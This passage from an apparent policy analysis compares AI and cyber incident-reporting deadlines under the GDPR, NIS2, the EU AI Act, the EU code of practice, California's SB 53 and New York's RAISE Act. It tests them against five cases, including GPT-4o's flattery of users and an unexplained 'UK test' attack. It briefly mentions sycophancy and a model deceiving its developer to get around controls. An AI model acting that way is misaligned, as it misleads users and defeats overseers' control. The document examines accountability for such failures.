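| GDPR, Article 33 | 72 hours | Awareness of a personal data breach | Not listed | In force |
| NIS2, Article 23 | 24 hours, then a fuller notice at 72 hours | Awareness of a significant incident | Likely root cause, a month after the fuller notice | In force through national laws |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Awareness of a serious incident | In a later, complete report with no fixed date | Disputed |
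| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness that the model was involved | Root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolution | Voluntary, in use |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Not required | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Not required | Starts 1 January 2027 |

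The GDPR's Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, gives organisations 72 hours "where feasible" to report a breach, and those that take longer must give reasons. The notice must describe the breach, roughly how many people and records it affects, its likely consequences and the organisation's response. The article doesn't list the cause of the breach, but *Notification of data breaches*, a summary by Greece's data protection authority (HDPA), does.

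The European Commission wants to extend the limit from 72 to 96 hours and concentrate on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* lists the proposal as still before the Parliament in late July 2026, so the 72-hour limit almost certainly still applies.

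It is unclear whether the incident reporting rules in Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force and postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices or hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. The text setting the new dates doesn't mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter from those main rules.

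Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats incident reporting as having applied since August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, instead applies reporting from the postponed dates. The bank's reading seems more workable because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the amendment also postponed the rules that define them.

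Most chatbots are more likely to fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the code of practice, and developers can either follow the code or comply in another way.

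In the United States, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, ahead of its own law's January start. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's law covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

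The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) list the same four items for an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Under both laws, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

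Either state's rules could change. A September executive order asked California's agencies for recommendations on expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In June, federal lawmakers from both parties proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

### Notifying first and explaining later

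NIS2 separates the two duties most clearly. In the early warning, due at 24 hours, the organisation mainly has to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. The 72-hour notice adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces of the intruder. The final report, a month later, describes the incident in detail and gives the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it. If the incident is still going on, the organisation sends a progress report instead and finishes the final report within a month of dealing with it.

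Suppose these rules had applied to the theft of Microsoft's signing key, and the reporting deadlines had run from the State Department's call to Microsoft on 16 June 2023.

- The warning due on 17 June could have reported suspicious access to government mailboxes, which was correct.
- The notice due on 19 June would probably have suggested stolen passwords or compromised devices, which was wrong.
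- The final report, due by 19 July, could have explained that the intruders forged tokens with a stolen key and admitted that Microsoft did not know how they had obtained it.

The GDPR has a looser version of this. Advisera's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* quotes the rule, which lets an organisation supply information in phases but sets no dates for the later ones. The organisation must also document the breach, its effects and the response so that the authority can check compliance.

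The AI code of practice is closer to NIS2. According to the text on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act site, the first report covers the dates, the harm, the model, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The code counts an incident as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, whether or not it has found the cause. The final report's deadline runs from that date, so a fast rollback can leave the developer with an earlier deadline for explaining the incident. If OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o on 29 April 2025 had resolved a serious incident under the code, the final report would have been due by 28 June. If OpenAI had taken another month to stop the model's flattery, the deadline would have been about a month later.

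The explanation can be fairly modest. The code's root cause analysis covers the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. For the attack in the UK test, replays with different instructions would supply much of this information. The code doesn't explicitly require developers to identify what in the training was responsible, and they can record that some information isn't yet available.

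Article 73 also permits an incomplete first report. The developer must then investigate without delay, but the article sets no deadline for the complete report. National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of the first notification, so they may have to act before anyone knows the cause. The developer's investigation must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until the developer has informed the authorities. Notifying them quickly therefore lets the developer's engineers start making such changes sooner.

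SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require follow-up reports. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. It could meet every reporting deadline in both states and never explain the failure. Both laws also exempt the reports from public records requests, so users who want an explanation will have to get it from the developer.

### The five cases after 1, 3, 15 and 30 days

The table combines the dates in the published accounts of the five cases. Each cell gives the state of mitigation, then the state of diagnosis. "Known" means investigators had evidence for both the trigger and the mechanism. A question mark means the answer is unclear from the accounts.

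| Case and date of detection | 1 day | 3 days | 15 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's outage, 18 November 2025 | Mitigated; known | Mitigated; known | Mitigated; known | Mitigated; known |
| Microsoft's signing key, 15 June 2023 | Not mitigated; ? | Not mitigated; suspected, wrongly | Mitigated; forgery known, theft unknown | Mitigated; forgery known, theft unknown |
| Anthropic's three bugs, 29 August 2025 | Partly mitigated; unknown | Partly mitigated; ? | Mostly mitigated; known | Mitigated; known |
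| GPT-4o's flattery, 27 April 2025 | Partly mitigated; ? | Mitigated; suspected | Mitigated; suspected | Mitigated; suspected |
| The UK test, 28 July 2026 | ?; unknown | ?; unknown | ?; unknown | ?; unknown |

The investigators may have known more than they published, especially in the UK test, where the first public statement came after a week. The mitigation column is blank for that test because the institute does not give the date it stopped allowing internet access. For GPT-4o, "suspected" refers to which part of the training caused the flattery.

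Two of the detection dates are judgement calls. ChatGPT's users may have noticed the flattery before 27 April. For Anthropic, the table starts from the jump in complaints on 29 August. If the first complaints in early August counted as detection, the 15-day point would fall before engineers started investigating, so the causes would be unknown. The 30-day point would fall at about the time of the first routing fix, when the causes were probably only partly known.

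Going by the dates in the table, investigators had established the cause in one case after three days. After 15 days they had established it in two cases, and half of it in Microsoft's. A 30-day deadline would have produced the same answers as a 15-day one, because two of the remaining questions were about what a model had learned and the third was about a theft that had left no logs.

After three days, all five organisations could have filled in most of New York's form. The date might have been the hardest item for Anthropic, because its first bug had started more than three weeks before the jump in complaints. The code of practice handles this better because it allows a best approximation of the date.

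Most of these failures would not have triggered the American laws, even if the laws had been in force. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, summarises SB 53's critical safety incidents as thefts of a model or losses of control that cause death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The statute also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Flattery and degraded answers fall well outside this definition, and the UK test probably does too, because it harmed nobody.

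Cloudflare's outage fits an existing rule better, since NIS2 covers companies that deliver web content. Cloudflare published its postmortem before a 24-hour warning would have been due.

### Whether early reports are worth having

The European Commission lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of Article 73, and neither requires a finished diagnosis. In the signing key case, for example, the State Department reported activity that it could not explain. Microsoft revoked the key eight days later, which also cut off the intruders at other organisations, few of which had the logs to detect them. If the department had waited until somebody could explain the theft, it would have waited at least nine months.

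BakerHostetler's breach statistics support the same argument. If organisations had to find the cause before reporting a breach, many reports would arrive weeks late, and about a third of those on network intrusions would never arrive.

Critics reply that early reports contain too little to be useful. TrustArc, which sells privacy compliance software, complains that the 72-hour rule forced teams to report incomplete information to meet the deadline. That is true, but the GDPR allows incomplete first reports. Aires (2025), in a thesis on breach notification, raises a more serious problem: some organisations hide breaches to escape penalties, while others report too much to protect themselves. Aires favours NIS2's two-stage model, even though its first deadline is earlier than the GDPR's. This suggests that the problem is partly how much an organisation must report at once, not only how soon.

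The strongest support for the critics may come from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that receive the reports. According to Bright Defense, the board and the EU's data protection supervisor backed both the 96-hour limit and the higher threshold for reporting. If early notices of every breach were very valuable to regulators, they would probably have objected.

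The extra day may not improve the reports much, though. White & Case (2026) quotes a lawyer, Hickman, who expects the change to make very little difference to most companies because first reports will still be high-level "of necessity". The five cases fit this view, since changing the three-day column to four days would not alter any of its entries on the cause, as far as the published dates show.

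A wrong report can do more damage than one with little detail. Microsoft's early theory, not the notification, prompted the fruitless British effort to collect victims' devices, which is evidence that premature explanations divert responders. A warning without a theory would not have prompted that effort, but it would also have given investigators less information.

More time does not guarantee accuracy either. Microsoft published its mistaken crash dump explanation 83 days after detection, when it faced no three-day deadline. A regulator that insists on a complete explanation by a fixed date might get more mistakes like that one. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make it somewhat easier for a company to admit what it doesn't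 know, though its lawyers may still worry about private lawsuits.

A form with four short items shouldn't take an engineer away from an investigation for long, but several forms with different deadlines are a greater burden. After one serious incident, a developer could owe reports to New York within 72 hours, the EU's AI Office within five days and California within 15 days, and might owe another to a data protection authority if personal data leaked. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a plan for a single reporting point for cybersecurity and data incidents, which would remove some of the duplication in Europe.

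Short deadlines also give companies a reason to be slow to recognise an incident. New York's wording limits this because the 72 hours start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody has formally decided that one did. The code of practice limits it less, because its deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which may take some diagnosis. A developer might read about a death on the day it happens and learn only months later, from the person's chat history, that its chatbot had played a part.

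*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the policy goal as one of seven dimensions in the design of a reporting system. Much of the disagreement seems to come from mixing two goals. A regulator that wants to warn others needs a brief notice within a day or two, while one that wants to prevent the next failure needs a good explanation, which may take months. A single report at 72 hours or 15 days is rather late for a warning and often too early for a good explanation.

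AI incident reporting itself has produced little evidence yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it reviews in 2027, and New York must follow in 2028. Neither law requires the state to compare developers' first reports with their later findings, which would show how often early reports are wrong.
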